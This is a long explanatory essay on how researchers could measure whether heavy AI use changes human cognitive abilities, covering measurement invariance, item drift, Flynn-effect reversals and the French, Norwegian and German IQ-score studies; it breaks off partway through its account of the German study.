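# Measuring whether widespread AI use changes human cognitive abilities

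## What would count as a change in cognitive ability

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands. A shopping list reduces what a person has to remember, a calculator does the arithmetic, and satellite navigation works out a driver's route. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text), have greatly widened the range of tasks people offload, which now includes drafting a letter or reasoning through a mathematics problem. Researchers want to know whether populations that use AI heavily become better or worse at thinking without it.

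Poll figures on how many people use AI or worry about its effects don't measure cognitive ability. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll from May 2026 in which 65% of US adults said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same poll, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, and 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on the models. Even this reported dependence describes a habit. A person can use a chatbot every day and still do well in an exam without one, or feel unharmed and do badly.

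### Abilities, skills and knowledge

A basic cognitive ability is a general mental capacity that people use across many tasks. The usual example is working memory, the capacity to hold a few things in mind while doing something with them. People use it both to take an order in a restaurant and to follow a long sentence. A skill is a learned competence at a particular kind of task, such as long division or parallel parking, that people maintain through practice. Knowledge is information that someone has learned and can still recall, such as the boiling point of water.

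Real tasks draw on knowledge, skill and working memory together. To multiply 17 by 6 mentally, a person needs the times tables (knowledge), a procedure for splitting the problem into 60 and 42 (a skill), and enough working memory to remember the 60 while working out the 42. A failure in any of these could produce a wrong answer. This is largely why test scores are hard to interpret, since a score only counts right answers and a researcher has to infer from it what changed in the person.

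Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without AI or any other tool, and assisted performance is how well the same person does it with the tool. The difference between the two shows how much the tool helps and is not evidence of harm. Testing for harm requires comparing unaided performance before and after AI use. Suppose someone scores 60 on a writing test before ever using a chatbot, 90 with one, and 60 again without it. Their unaided score is unchanged, so there is no sign of harm. A final score of 50 would show harm, because their unaided performance would have declined.

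A cohort is a group of people who were born, or started school, in the same years. Children who started school in 2023 are one cohort, and they are among the first to do all their schooling after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Researchers usually report score differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores spread around the average. Adult men's heights have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so a difference of 0.1 SD is 7 millimetres, which is too small to notice by eye from across a room. IQ tests have an average of 100 and an SD of 15 points.

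### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI is making people worse at thinking can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In the mildest sense, a change in cognitive ability means that a person does worse just after losing access to AI. A researcher can show this in an afternoon by randomly assigning people to work with or without a chatbot, then taking the chatbot away and giving everyone the same unaided test. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so any gap at the end comes from the chatbot or from chance. Even a gap caused by the chatbot may not reflect a lasting loss of ability, because people who have just lost a good tool may be annoyed, try less hard, or need ten minutes to get used to doing the work themselves again.

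Lasting loss of a skill is a stronger claim and takes months to establish. Researchers need to test people without AI before they start using it and again months later. They also need a comparison group who carried on without AI over the same period, because people get rusty or bored for other reasons. Ideally, they would then let everyone practise for a few hours and test them again. An accountant who has stopped doing sums by hand but is back to full speed by the end of the day has a much smaller problem than one who must relearn the skill from scratch.

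A young person who never acquires a skill cannot show a decline in it. A pupil who relies on a chatbot through three years of algebra will very likely know more algebra at the end than at the start, so a study that looks only for decline will miss the shortfall in her learning. Researchers can detect it only by comparing her with similar pupils of the same age who learned without the chatbot. They also have to follow both groups for some years, because some slow starters catch up.

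To show that the average ability of a whole population has shifted, researchers need representative samples from different years, supervision that prevents test-takers from using chatbots, and a test whose scores mean the same thing each time. An average can change without any individual changing, because different people took the test. It can also change slowly through replacement, as new cohorts grow up with less of a skill than earlier ones while no adult loses any. If adults aged 18 to 77 form sixty year-groups of about equal size, ten years of newcomers make up one-sixth of them. If every newcomer scored 0.1 SD lower than earlier cohorts, the adult average would fall by less than 0.02 SD after a decade, or about a quarter of an IQ point. A survey of 18-year-olds alone would show the full 0.1 SD drop.

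Most early research on AI can show, at best, a drop in performance just after people lose access to it. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) searched for studies of harm and found 22 recent empirical papers on AI. All 22 took measurements on a single occasion, though two also had parts that lasted weeks. Most were cross-sectional, meaning that they compared people at one moment without assigning them to different conditions, and the papers relied more on self-reports than the older literature on phones and television did. The review reasonably attributes this to how new the subject is, but measurements from a single occasion cannot show a lasting loss or a failure to learn.

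### Why skills may be at risk and basic abilities may not

Four psychologists, Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), offer a short and fairly careful account of what to expect. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People acquire skills through practice, and practice keeps skills from fading.
2. Someone who hands a task over to AI entirely gets no practice at it.
3. So wholesale offloading will hinder the learning of new skills and let old ones decay.
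4. Basic abilities, unlike skills, hardly respond to practice.
5. So the loss of practice will probably do them less harm.

The claim about skills is well supported. Psychologists have studied practice for over a century, and Cash and colleagues cite school pupils who did worse in mathematics after practising with a chatbot that gave them answers, and endoscopists who found fewer precancerous growths without AI than before it was introduced where they worked. Knowledge seems to be affected similarly. People who can store information on a computer while they study remember less of it later, apparently partly because they put in less effort.

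Whether AI does all of the work or only part of it matters a good deal, though. A student with a hard problem might let the AI submit the answer, let it answer and then go through the solution, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. In the mathematics experiment, pupils whose chatbot acted as a tutor did no worse afterwards than pupils who had no chatbot. So even for skills, the number of hours spent with AI would, by itself, be a poor guide to the damage.

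The part about basic abilities needs more scrutiny. Cash and colleagues support it with the observation that basic abilities resist change. Their main evidence for this resistance comes from cognitive training, in which people practise a demanding mental task in the hope of becoming sharper in general. They get better at the task, but the improvement mostly does not extend to other tasks. Learning to repeat back longer strings of digits, for example, does not make someone better at following an argument. Psychologists call this a failure of transfer. Where training does change something broader, according to a review that Cash and colleagues cite, people mainly learn to use their existing capacity more efficiently rather than gain more of it. The failure of transfer and the resistance to change are therefore largely the same evidence.

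Training studies test whether adding practice helps, not whether taking it away does harm. Extra food does not make a well-fed child taller, but a child who goes hungry for years ends up shorter. Training programmes also tend to last weeks, while people may offload to AI for decades. A programme's failure to raise an ability may therefore be very weak evidence about the effects of such a long change in habit.

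Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest gains in basic abilities, and they cite a 2018 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob on how much education improves intelligence. School involves years of varied mental effort, little of which resembles working-memory exercises, yet IQ scores rise with schooling. If that much effort can raise scores, basic abilities may be less fixed than the training studies suggest, and pupils who leave much of that effort to a chatbot might miss part of the gain.

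A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that IQ tests commonly include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly, so schooling may raise scores through skills and knowledge while leaving the underlying capacities about the same. This reply preserves the claim about basic abilities, but it also implies that AI could lower IQ scores by weakening skills alone, without affecting anyone's working memory. Researchers can check this by looking at the parts of a test separately. If only skills suffer, scores on vocabulary and arithmetic should fall while scores on digit recall and abstract puzzles hold steady.

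There is also the matter of size. A pupil with a chatbot still goes to school. Whatever the chatbot costs her in basic ability, it should be some fraction of what schooling adds, and schooling adds a modest amount. (This assumes that AI does nothing worse than cancel some of the benefit of lessons, which seems fair but is an assumption.)

On balance, the argument looks sound for an adult who finished school long ago and now has AI write emails, but for a seven-year-old it is mostly a guess. Cash and colleagues do not claim to know whether offloading over many years, or in early childhood, could change basic abilities as schooling seems to. In *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, a news report on their article, Dolan (2026) is more confident, writing that the "underlying mental hardware" will likely remain intact. Cash and colleagues write only that it "may be less likely"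 to suffer, or at least not to the same extent.

There is little direct evidence on how AI affects basic cognitive abilities. Žnidarič and colleagues also collected 565 papers, nearly all on older digital technologies. Roughly 35% of those dealt with attention, and just under 20% each with memory and executive functioning (planning and self-control). The AI papers mostly cover critical thinking, creativity and performance at specific tasks. The claim that basic abilities are resilient to AI use is therefore, for now, an inference from research on older technologies.

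Cash and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI might change how willing people are to think, which the distinction between skills and abilities does not cover. Tests measure what people can do when asked to try, so someone who can reason as well as ever but no longer bothers to at home or at work could get the same score as before. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 51% of users said that relying on the models at least sometimes felt like laziness or cutting corners, and an ability test could miss that.

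### From individual losses to a population average

Suppose AI does change the unaided performance of the people who use it. The effect on the whole population is then a simple product:

change in population average = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed

Exposure means how much AI a person uses, what they use it for, and when they started. If half of people lose 0.1 standard deviations (SD) each and the rest don't change, the average falls by 0.05 SD, or 0.75 IQ points (one SD is 15 points). One person's IQ score can differ by more than that between two tests in the same month, so nobody would notice such a loss in themselves. Researchers could detect it only in the averages of thousands of people.

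The average effect has to cover everyone exposed, including anyone who gains. Suppose half the population uses AI. If half of those users lose 0.3 SD and the other half, who use the chatbot as a tutor, gain 0.1 SD, then users on average lose 0.1 SD and the population again falls by 0.75 points. It would fall as much if 5% of people lost a full SD and nobody else changed. A school or a health service would want to respond differently to these situations, but nobody could distinguish them using only the population average.

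The share exposed depends heavily on who counts as a user. Suppose the loss per user is still 0.1 SD. If everyone who used a language model in the past week counts, 65% by Rainie and Anderson's figure, the population average falls by 0.065 SD, or about one IQ point. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 19% of adults used AI at least six days a week in August 2026. If only they count, the average falls by about 0.3 of a point.

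Polls disagree even about near-daily use. Edelman's figure for March 2026 was 8%, while *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults that February, found that about a quarter used chatbots daily. Differences in wording or sampling presumably explain most of the gap, but the choice of poll still changes the predicted shift threefold.

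The multiplication also works only if AI doesn't affect non-users, and it may. If a school stops setting essays because chatbots can write them, pupils who never use a chatbot lose the practice too. Researchers would count those pupils as unexposed, so a comparison of users with non-users would understate the harm, and the true fall would be larger than the formula gives.

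## Whether a test score means the same thing in different years

To detect a shift of about one IQ point in a population's average, researchers need a test whose scores mean the same thing every year. Average scores on an ordinary IQ test can move by more than a point even when people's cognitive abilities haven't changed. For example, a vocabulary question gets harder as its word drops out of use, and a picture puzzle gets easier when similar puzzles become common in phone games.

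A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability get the same expected score whatever group or year they belong to. This matters for the same reason that a dieter should use the same bathroom scale throughout. A scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows how much weight she has lost, as long as it read two kilos heavy at the start.

Psychologists usually define invariance with a factor model. The model treats ability as something nobody can observe directly but that affects scores on several subtests, the short tests that make up an IQ test. For each subtest,

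score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Ability is measured in standard deviations, with zero set at the first year's average. The intercept is the expected score of a person whose ability is zero on this scale, and the loading is how much the expected score rises with each additional standard deviation of ability. Error covers everything else that affects the score, such as lucky guesses or a knack for one kind of puzzle.

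Suppose a subtest has a loading of 0.8, and over ten years it gets harder by 0.3 SD for everyone because its wording has dated. Nobody's ability has changed, but the average score falls by 0.3 SD. A researcher who assumes that the intercept stayed the same has only ability left to explain the fall, and solves

−0.3 = 0.8 × change in ability

The researcher estimates that ability fell by 0.375 SD, or 5.6 IQ points, although it did not fall. The error is larger than the drop in scores because the researcher divides that drop by the loading. With a loading of 0.5, the error would be 0.6 SD.

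A full IQ test reduces this problem because it combines about ten subtests. If the subtests correlate with each other at about 0.5 and one gets 0.3 SD harder, the overall score falls by roughly 0.04 SD, or 0.6 IQ points. That is still close to the size of the change researchers hope to detect.

### Four levels of invariance

To check for invariance, researchers fit the factor model to the data from both years, then require more and more of its parts to be equal across years. If requiring equal intercepts, for example, makes the model fit clearly worse, invariance fails at that level. Each level in the table keeps the requirements of the one above it.

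| Level | What must match across years | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests go with which ability | The general structure of the test, but no amounts |
| Metric | The loadings | How widely ability varies, and how it relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average ability |
| Strict | The amount of error in each subtest | The spread of raw scores, and the share of people below a pass mark |

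With metric invariance, a one-SD difference in ability corresponds to the same difference in marks in both years. A researcher can therefore test whether an extra year of schooling went with the same difference in ability in 2005 as in 2025. The researcher still can't compare the averages, because an intercept may have moved, as it did in the example of the dated subtest. Any claim that a population has become better or worse at thinking requires scalar invariance.

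Strict invariance matters mainly for cut-offs. When a test becomes noisier, scores spread out, and more people fall below a low pass mark even though nobody's ability has changed. A ministry that counts failing pupils could mistake this for a decline in ability among the weakest pupils.

The scalar check compares subtests with one another, so it can miss a distortion that affects them all in proportion to their loadings. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If ability fell by 0.2 SD, their averages should fall by 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10 SD. If the average on the first subtest falls by 0.16 SD and the other two don't move, no single change in ability fits the pattern, and scalar invariance fails. But if all three subtests got harder in proportion to their loadings, the model would fit perfectly, and the researcher would report a fall in ability that had not occurred.

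IQ tests often fail this kind of check. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five tests whose scores had changed between cohorts. They had original Dutch data from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS, a standard IQ test for adults; 1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's intelligence test (1982 to 1993), and they reanalysed two published data sets, from Estonia and Denmark. They concluded that invariance across cohorts was untenable. Some subtests, but not all, showed uniform bias, meaning that people of the same ability scored differently depending on their cohort, and the difference was the same at every level of ability.

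Wicherts and colleagues were addressing a debate about the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century. Their result means that we can't treat the whole rise as growth in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. For the same reason, we can't treat a negative Flynn effect, a fall in average scores from one cohort to the next, as a loss of those abilities without checking.

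### Linking one edition of a test to the next

Published IQ scores can't on their own show whether a population's abilities have changed, because publishers reset the scale with each new edition of a test. According to Ramus in *Declining global IQ*, this happens about once a decade. The publisher gives the new edition to a fresh representative sample and sets that sample's average at 100, a step known as re-norming. The average is therefore 100 in every edition, even if abilities have changed between editions, so researchers who want to measure a change have to link the editions in some other way.

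One way to compare scores from different years is to use anchor items, which are questions that appear in both editions of a test. If people in 2030 do better on the anchors than people did in 2020, researchers infer that the 2030 group is more able, and they use the anchors to place the new questions on the old scale. This works only if the anchors haven't become easier or harder for people of the same ability, a change called item drift. To check a question for drift, researchers match people from the two years who did equally well on the other questions and compare their results on that question.

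Pass rates on individual questions can change a lot over time, and in different directions. *Putting the Flynn effect under the microscope* analyzes single questions from a mathematics test that American children took between 1986 and 2004. Pass rates rose on some questions, sometimes by ten percentage points or more, and stayed flat or fell on others. A researcher with a small set of anchors could have found a gain, no change or a loss, depending on which questions it included.

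Linking error is the uncertainty that comes from the choice of anchor items, the questions that two editions of a test share. If two editions share 25 anchors that drift at random with an SD of 0.3 on the ability scale, the linking error is 0.3 divided by the square root of 25, which is 0.06 SD, or nearly one IQ point. Testing more people would not reduce this error, because it comes from the questions. It can be reduced only by using more anchors or ones that drift less. This is a serious limit for a study of AI, since the whole effect might be about one point.

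Flynn often linked editions differently, by giving both to the same people. If they score 103 on the old edition and 100 on the new one, the old norm group was easier to beat, so the population has presumably improved since. This method is weaker because the two editions contain different questions. Pearson, which publishes the Wechsler tests in France, says it cannot guarantee the same difficulty from one edition of its children's scale, the WISC, to the next. IQ is calculated from ten subtests in the fourth edition and seven in the fifth, and many questions changed within the subtests they share.

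Researchers can keep a test's content the same by giving one edition to successive cohorts. They still have to account for period effects, which influence people of all ages at the same time, and for any changes in the kind of people they recruited.

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used both methods in one sample, from the Louisville Twin Study. The study followed 1,187 children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999 and tested them at up to five ages from 7 to 15. It used three editions of the WISC in that time, so the model had separate terms for a child's date of birth and the edition the child took.

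Both methods indicate that overall IQ rose. Later-born children scored about three points higher per decade, and scores dropped when a new edition with tougher norms came in. The results are much less consistent about which abilities rose. When scores are compared by date of birth, verbal IQ rose slightly faster than performance IQ, the nonverbal part of the test (3.1 points a decade against 2.9, a gap well within the margin of error). When they are compared by edition, performance IQ changed more than verbal IQ at four of the five ages. At age 9, performance IQ changed by 13 points over the two new editions.

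Results for single subtests were stranger. On Digit Span, in which children repeat strings of digits, 12- and 15-year-olds scored higher when a new edition arrived, by the equivalent of 7.5 IQ points over the whole study. Giangrande and colleagues suggest that the re-norming may have been inadequate or that the newer versions may have been easier. Either way, the shift is much larger than any effect AI is likely to have on digit recall in a decade. Comparing editions seems to work tolerably well for overall IQ but poorly for particular skills, where AI is most likely to have an effect.

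### The French dispute

In 2015, Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that the average IQ in France had fallen by 3.8 points in about a decade. Thompson (2015), in *Is France sinking even further?*, quotes their description of the data. When the publisher prepared the fourth edition of the French WAIS in 2008–9, it gave both that edition and the third, from 1999, to 79 people aged 30 to 63. About half took the old edition first and half the new one, to balance practice effects, and the two tests were an average of 27 days apart. The group scored lower against the 1999 norms than against the new ones. Dutton and Lynn concluded that the French had performed better in 1999 and so had been more intelligent then.

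The claim that intelligence had fallen was widely covered in the popular press, according to Gonthier (2023) in *L’évolution de l’intelligence humaine*. A member of the lower house of the French parliament asked whether the government would put intelligence at the centre of its future decisions. The government replied that findings of a fall called for the greatest caution and that scientists were far from agreeing on them.

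The small sample, which Ramus and other critics often point to, is a weaker objection than it looks, because everyone took both editions. Comparing each person's two scores removes most of the noise. If scores on the two editions correlate at 0.9, the 79 differences would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, and chance would typically move their average by about 0.75 of a point. The reported gap is five times that, so a larger sample would probably have shown a gap as well.

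The questions are a much bigger problem. Thompson noticed early on that scores for arithmetic and recalling digits had hardly changed. The largest apparent falls were in Information, a test of general knowledge, and Comprehension, a test of everyday practical and social understanding. Vocabulary scores had also dropped a good deal, but Thompson pointed out that one or two badly chosen words might explain the drop.

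Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed Dutton and Lynn's data and found a significant decline only on subtests that mainly measure cultural knowledge. They found the same in a second set of data, where performance on the other subtests was constant. In the five subtests that had declined, about a quarter of the questions were significantly harder for recent test-takers than for people of equal ability in the original norm sample. A hypothetical example is a question about prices in francs, which France stopped using in 2002. The size of the decline on a subtest correlated at 0.95 with its cultural load, meaning how far it depends on knowledge from a particular culture.

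That correlation is very high, but a WAIS has only about a dozen subtests, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. I think the constant scores on the other subtests are stronger evidence against Dutton and Lynn, who had argued that the decline was biological. A biological decline in general intelligence should show up in abstract puzzles at least as clearly as in general knowledge.

*Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* (Gonthier and Grégoire, 2022) extended the work to three French editions of the WAIS, from 1989, 1999 and 2009. It compared only the questions that were the same or nearly the same across editions, which removes the publisher's changes. Over half of these questions had still drifted. Verbal questions tended to get harder, while two nonverbal subtests, Block Design (copying patterns with coloured blocks) and Matrix Reasoning (finding the missing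 piece of a pattern), got easier. Most of the changes were small, but together they hid a rise in ability between 1989 and 2009. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper estimates that the drift understated the rise by about 3 IQ points, nearly as much as the fall that Dutton and Lynn reported.

In the same discussion, readers raised two good objections. One was that publishers choose which questions to keep and may drop those that have become too easy or too hard, so the surviving questions probably drifted less than the dropped ones. The other was that if people no longer know the words, that is a real decline. It might be, but a fixed list of words from 1989 can't show this, because it leaves out the new words people have learned since. To show that vocabulary had shrunk, researchers would need to draw a new sample of words from each period's language.

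Scores on abstract puzzles may also change in meaning over time, even if the puzzles stay the same. Raven's Matrices, a set of geometric puzzles, has not changed since 1936. But Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, propose that people born more recently approach analogies differently and look for more abstract relations between the figures, which would make some puzzles easier for them than for earlier cohorts. Ramus takes roughly the opposite view, arguing that the test requires no prior knowledge and so cannot go out of date as verbal tests do. The drift that Gonthier and Grégoire found in Matrix Reasoning fits Fox and Mitchum's proposal better than Ramus's view.

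This doesn't rule out some kind of decline in France. Gonthier reports that two further studies, covering about two decades, found no fall in average intelligence but raised questions about education. The dispute shows how easily a few dozen outdated test questions can make a nation's intelligence appear to change, even when AI isn't involved.

### How AI could distort the scores

AI gives test scores several new ways to go wrong, and they don't all push in the same direction.

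Cheating is the most obvious reason a test score might not mean the same thing in different years. Many surveys now test people online at home, where nobody can see whether they are using a chatbot. Suppose 10% of test-takers use one and each gains 1 SD. The average rises by 0.1 SD, or 1.5 IQ points, which is more than enough to hide a real loss of one point. The results would mix assisted and unaided scores, and the researcher wouldn't know which were which. Even if the test and its rules stay the same, the distortion grows if more people cheat each year or if chatbots get better at the questions.

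Cheating with a chatbot leaves traces in the factor model. Weak and strong pupils who paste in the same question get much the same answer, so their scores depend less on ability and the factor loadings shrink. A chatbot is very useful for an untimed vocabulary question but nearly useless for repeating digits that someone has just read aloud. So if vocabulary scores jump in an online survey while digit recall stays flat, cheating is a more plausible explanation than a sudden improvement in people's vocabulary.

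Proctoring, or supervising a test to prevent outside help, mostly solves this problem. But if a survey switches to supervision halfway through, scores will drop when the help disappears, and the drop will look like a loss of ability. Researchers can tell the two apart only if some people take the test both ways, or if people are randomly assigned to home or supervised testing in the year of the change. Students take ALEKS, an online mathematics assessment, both with and without supervision, so it is useful for looking for a gap between supervised and unsupervised scores.

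Leaked questions can inflate scores even when the test is supervised. Test-takers have always passed questions on, but now a chatbot trained on web text may also reproduce a question someone once posted online, or a close copy of it, when a pupil asks for practice. Anchor items are especially vulnerable because researchers have to reuse them. Suppose 5 of 20 anchors leak and each becomes easier by 0.8 SD. The average anchor is then easier by 0.2 SD, and researchers who assume all 20 are as hard as before will overestimate the new cohort's ability by 3 IQ points. If only a few anchors leak, they stand out from the rest and researchers can drop them. If most leak, the secure ones will look like the outliers, and dropping them will make the error worse.

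Low effort lowers test scores. Most research tests have no consequences for the people who take them, and someone who normally gives such problems to a chatbot may see little point in solving them unaided. If an extra 5% of people stop trying and each scores 1 SD below their usual level, the average falls by 0.05 SD, or 0.75 points on a scale with an SD of 15, even though nobody has lost any ability.

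Low effort is also the distortion that invariance checks are least able to detect. A bored person does worse at nearly everything, so scores on all the subtests fall together, much as they would if general ability had declined. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as answers given too quickly for the person to have read the question (hasty reading is already a concern in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds) or accuracy that falls towards the end of a session. They can also pay a random half of the sample for correct answers. If a new cohort trails an old one by much less when money is at stake, much of the gap was due to effort.

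If AI makes people less willing to think, as Cash and colleagues suggest it might, the change could show up in test scores. It would be worth reporting, but as a fall in willingness rather than ability.

Finally, AI may change which questions seem familiar. A reasoning problem might describe a clerk who files letters by date and sender. A pupil who has never filed anything, because software does it, has to work out the setting before starting on the logic. The question is harder for her than it was for her mother at the same age, even though she reasons just as well. AI could also make some questions easier than they were for earlier cohorts. Chatbots tend to lay out arguments in numbered steps, so a logic question in that format may be familiar to pupils who have read hundreds of them.

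Researchers can replace the filing clerk in a question with a more current setting, but they then lose that question as an anchor for comparing scores across years. They shouldn't update a question that tests a skill AI has taken over. If a question is meant to test whether pupils can write a formal letter, and they no longer can because a chatbot writes theirs, lower scores on it reflect a real loss of that skill.

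### When a real loss breaks invariance

A failed invariance check shows only that a change in the modelled ability can't account for all the changes in the scores. One of the other possible causes is a real loss confined to one skill, so a failed check doesn't show that the decline was an illusion, although the French case may suggest that it does.

Suppose the earlier subtest with a loading of 0.8 tests arithmetic. This time its questions are exactly as hard as before, but people have stopped doing sums and have lost 0.3 SD of arithmetic skill, while their general ability is unchanged. At every level of general ability, people now score 0.3 SD lower, the same drop as when the wording had dated. The factor model puts both changes into the intercept, and researchers cannot tell them apart from total subtest scores, however much data they collect.

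The argument from practice predicts losses in the skills that people hand over to AI and little change in basic abilities. If the prediction is right, measurement invariance should fail. A researcher who discards every subtest that fails the check would then discard the evidence of those losses and report that AI had done no harm.

Norway's military test scores are an example of this ambiguity. The armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954, with sections on figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Scores rose for decades and then fell. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the fall came mainly from the word and number sections and did not reflect a decline in general mental ability. They warn against using the scores to study change over time without allowing for changes in how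 the test works.

The questions never changed, so a publisher's revision can't explain the fall in scores. Words can still become dated in an unchanged test, so the verbal result may be similar to the French one. The fall in the number section is harder to dismiss, because arithmetic doesn't become dated as vocabulary does. Young men who do worse at it may well have less skill than their predecessors, although schools might also have stopped teaching 1950s-style problems.

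Comparing results on individual questions can help researchers decide between these explanations. A bare sum such as 17 × 6 has no wording to go out of date. If people do worse on bare sums as well as on word problems, they have probably lost the skill or never acquired it. If they do worse only on problems about shillings and bushels, the questions are out of date. Researchers can also give people ten minutes of practice with the old format, which should be enough to get used to an unfamiliar layout but not to learn multiplication.

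A population that could no longer do arithmetic without a chatbot would have lost something, whatever had happened to its general intelligence. Some researchers would still call a loss of this kind unimportant because it leaves general intelligence unchanged. Critics made a similar argument about the Flynn effect, calling the gains "hollow" because they were not in proportion to how strongly each subtest reflects general ability. Giangrande and colleagues found such mismatches in eight of their eleven subtests but reject the label. They point out that the harm from iodine deficiency or a traumatic brain injury doesn't follow the general factor exactly either, and that nobody considers it insignificant for that reason.

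Even when a test measures the same ability in the same way across years, a change in scores doesn't show what caused it. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German students' scores on an invariant test of figural reasoning fell between 2012 and 2022. ChatGPT came out only near the end of that period.

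## Why IQ scores were already falling in some countries

The Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores, is named after James Flynn, who documented it in the United States and elsewhere in the 1980s. The usual figure is three points a decade, but gains varied widely. The average score of Dutch conscripts rose 21 points between 1952 and 1982, or seven a decade. Gains were about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning through unfamiliar problems) as on tests of crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary). Researchers most often credit better nutrition around birth, better medical care and better schooling, but haven't settled how much each contributed.

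In several rich countries, the rise in IQ scores later stopped or reversed. Denmark tests all 18-year-old men it considers for military service, and Jarrett (2008) describes an analysis of their scores by Thomas Teasdale and David Owen. Men tested in the late 1990s scored about two points higher than men tested in 1988, but scores for the 23,000 men tested in 2003–4 had fallen almost to the 1988 level. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a later study of Danish men, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

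All of these falls came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused them, but they make it harder to measure how chatbots affect scores. Suppose a country's average was dropping by 0.2 points a year before 2022 and keeps dropping at that rate. By 2032 it will be two points lower, and a researcher who compares the two years would be wrong to attribute any of that drop to AI. If scores were instead rising by 0.2 points a year before 2022 and then stayed flat for a decade, AI could have lowered them by two points relative to the earlier trend, and the same comparison would show no change.

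### Comparing brothers in Norway

In Norway, average scores began to fall with men born after 1975. Several researchers worried that the cause was dysgenics, the hypothesis that less able parents have more children, so each generation inherits slightly less potential. On this view, better schools and food had masked the decline for decades. Other researchers pointed to migration. Both explanations describe a composition effect, in which the average changes because different people are taking the test, without any individual changing.

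Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested these explanations by comparing brothers. They matched conscription test scores for the vast majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 to government registers of each man's parents and siblings.

Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and which genes each one gets doesn't depend on his birth year. They also share their parents' education and their family's origins. So if the national average fell only because the mix of families was changing, the decline would appear in comparisons between families, but younger brothers should score no worse than older ones, apart from the usual effect of birth order.

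To measure the trend between families, Bratsberg and Rogeberg took the average score of first-born sons in each birth year. It rose from the 1962 cohort to the 1975 cohort and then fell just as clearly. For the trend within families they started with a simple model, which Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains in plain language. In effect,

score = family average + birth-order effect + birth-year effect + chance

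Suppose a first-born son born in 1980 scores 104 and his brother born in 1985 scores 101. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of everything their family gave them both. Later-born children typically score a little lower, so suppose birth order accounts for one of the three points. The remaining two points over five years suggest a decline of 0.4 points a year. One pair of brothers can't establish a decline, because either might have slept badly before the test, but such accidents average out over thousands of pairs.

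In this model, IQ scores within families rose until around 1975 and then fell. The fall within families was substantially smaller than the fall between families, so dysgenics or migration could explain the difference.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg then looked only at families whose first two children were boys, and accounted for three more things:

- **Regression to the mean.** A top scorer's brother usually scores above average but lower than he did, because brothers share only some of their luck. Allowing for this gives a better estimate of how the second brother should have done.
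- **A changing birth-order effect.** If second sons become more likely to finish secondary school, they catch up with their older brothers. A model with a fixed birth-order effect would mistake this for a gentler national decline.
- **Missing scores.** Towards the end of the period more men had no score, and their brothers tended to score low. Weaker candidates were dropping out of the data, so the true decline was larger than the raw averages showed.

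With these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched completely. The registers also showed no evidence that less able men were having more children, and if anything they were having fewer.

This is strong evidence against dysgenics, and against any other cause that differs between families but not between brothers. It doesn't identify the cause, as Bratsberg says. The cause could be anything that changed between the childhoods of a boy born in 1975 and his brother born in 1985, including what schools taught and how children spent their evenings.

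The decline in scores could also come from the test itself. If a word in the vocabulary section fell out of use between 1993 and 2003, the younger brother faced a harder question than the older one. Comparing brothers can't separate this item drift from a real loss of ability, because both would appear as differences within families. The "environmental" cause in the paper's title therefore has to be read broadly enough to include an outdated test.

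In the reanalysis by Nordmo and colleagues, IQ scores rose until 1993, when men born in 1975 turned 18. This rise, part of the Flynn effect, came mostly from figure matrices, whereas the later fall was in the word and number sections. The fall was therefore not a reversal of the earlier gains.

The Norwegian test has also been less constant than researchers often assume. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reports that the arithmetic section changed to multiple choice in the 1990s, around the time scores peaked, and that the whole test moved to computers in 2011. Multiple choice should make arithmetic easier, because a guess can be right, so the new format is an unlikely cause of the fall. But arithmetic scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable, which makes it harder to rule out a change in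 the test as an explanation.

### A fall on an invariant test in Germany

The German results don't have the problem of dated words, because the test used geometric figures. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* covers three representative samples of 15-year-olds: 3,889 pupils in 2012, 7,142 in 2018 and 8,443 in 2022. Each pupil had 14 minutes for 16 puzzles. Each puzzle showed a sequence of three figures, and the pupil had to work out the rule and choose the two missing elements. Pupils got the mark only if both choices were correct.

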